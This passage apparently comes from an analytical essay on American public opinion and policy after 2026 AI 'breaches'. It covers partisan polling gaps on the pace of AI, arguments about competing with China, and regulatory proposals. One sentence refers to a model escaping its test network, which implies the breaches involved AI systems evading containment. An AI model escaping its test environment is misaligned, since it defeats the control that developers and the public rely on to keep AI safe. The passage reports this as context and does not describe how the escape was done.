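Democrats were more worried about the pace of AI than Republicans before the breaches, but not by much. The difference grew considerably by October:

| Economist/YouGov: share who say AI is advancing too fast | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| 2–5 October (registered voters) | 82% | 74% | 59% |

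The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 5 points in late May to 23 in October. If each party's figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is typical for polls of this size, the gap could change by about 11 points through chance. It grew by more than that, whether measured from late May (18 points) or early May (14 points). Some of the growth could be due to the switch to registered voters, who tend to be more partisan. The fall among Republicans alone is within the margin of error.

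Other autumn polls found wide partisan gaps. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. CBS News and YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. A Fox News poll in January had found a 10-point gap.

Politicians probably contributed more to the partisan split than the breaches themselves, since members of both parties received the same news. In September President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats began using his position against Republicans in the midterm campaign. Voters often follow their own party's leaders. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Shared alarm can therefore turn into a party dispute within weeks, much as skeptics of the value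 of warning shots expect. An engineer who heard mainly from one side might then conclude that the public wanted restraint, or that only the other party did.

Republicans and Democrats still largely agreed on some points. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority. A Republican could therefore object to a model escaping its test network without wanting companies to slow down.

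### Competition with China

Trump's main argument against a slowdown was that China would overtake the United States. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. Most Americans put safety first when pollsters make them choose. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters had already favoured careful development, and two in ten had preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

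These questions don't show how people would react if the United States slowed down and China pulled ahead. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that nothing would force China to restrain itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to have favoured restraint if other countries also held back.

Others rejected the comparison. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why Americans should think, "they're doing it, so we have to do it". By Bicchieri's test, someone who won't accept other people's behaviour as an excuse is treating caution as a moral rule. If AI developers thought the same way, a norm among their companies wouldn't collapse as soon as one rival broke it.

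### What governments did

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. Regulation was already popular in August 2025, when 68% told Reuters and Ipsos that the government should regulate AI to protect public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

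The federal government did little in the months after the breaches. Trump said the country could have some guardrails, but called warnings about AI a "hoax" and relied on the voluntary pledge that companies signed at the White House. The Republican-led House of Representatives was in recess until November. One of the more drastic bills before Congress would pause data centre construction until lawmakers passed protections against the dangers of AI. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) notes that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, before the breaches, and that it has not become law.

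Some of the most important rules elsewhere also predate the breaches. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law may have encouraged companies to disclose what happened in 2026, so it is harder to attribute their openness to a professional norm. The European Union postponed some duties under its AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The postponed duties mainly concern uses of AI such as screening job applicants, so the delay is weak evidence that European officials had become more tolerant of careless testing.

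Support as broad as 86% may have had little effect because few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens. Birkland's research on disasters suggests that an organised group can use an event to overcome this, and by 2026 supporters of regulation had money and ready-made proposals. The groups already existed before July, and the breaches gave them a good example to cite.

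The Democrats' victory in November changed the prospects for legislation more than the breaches had. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, was still a draft with a single Republican backer.
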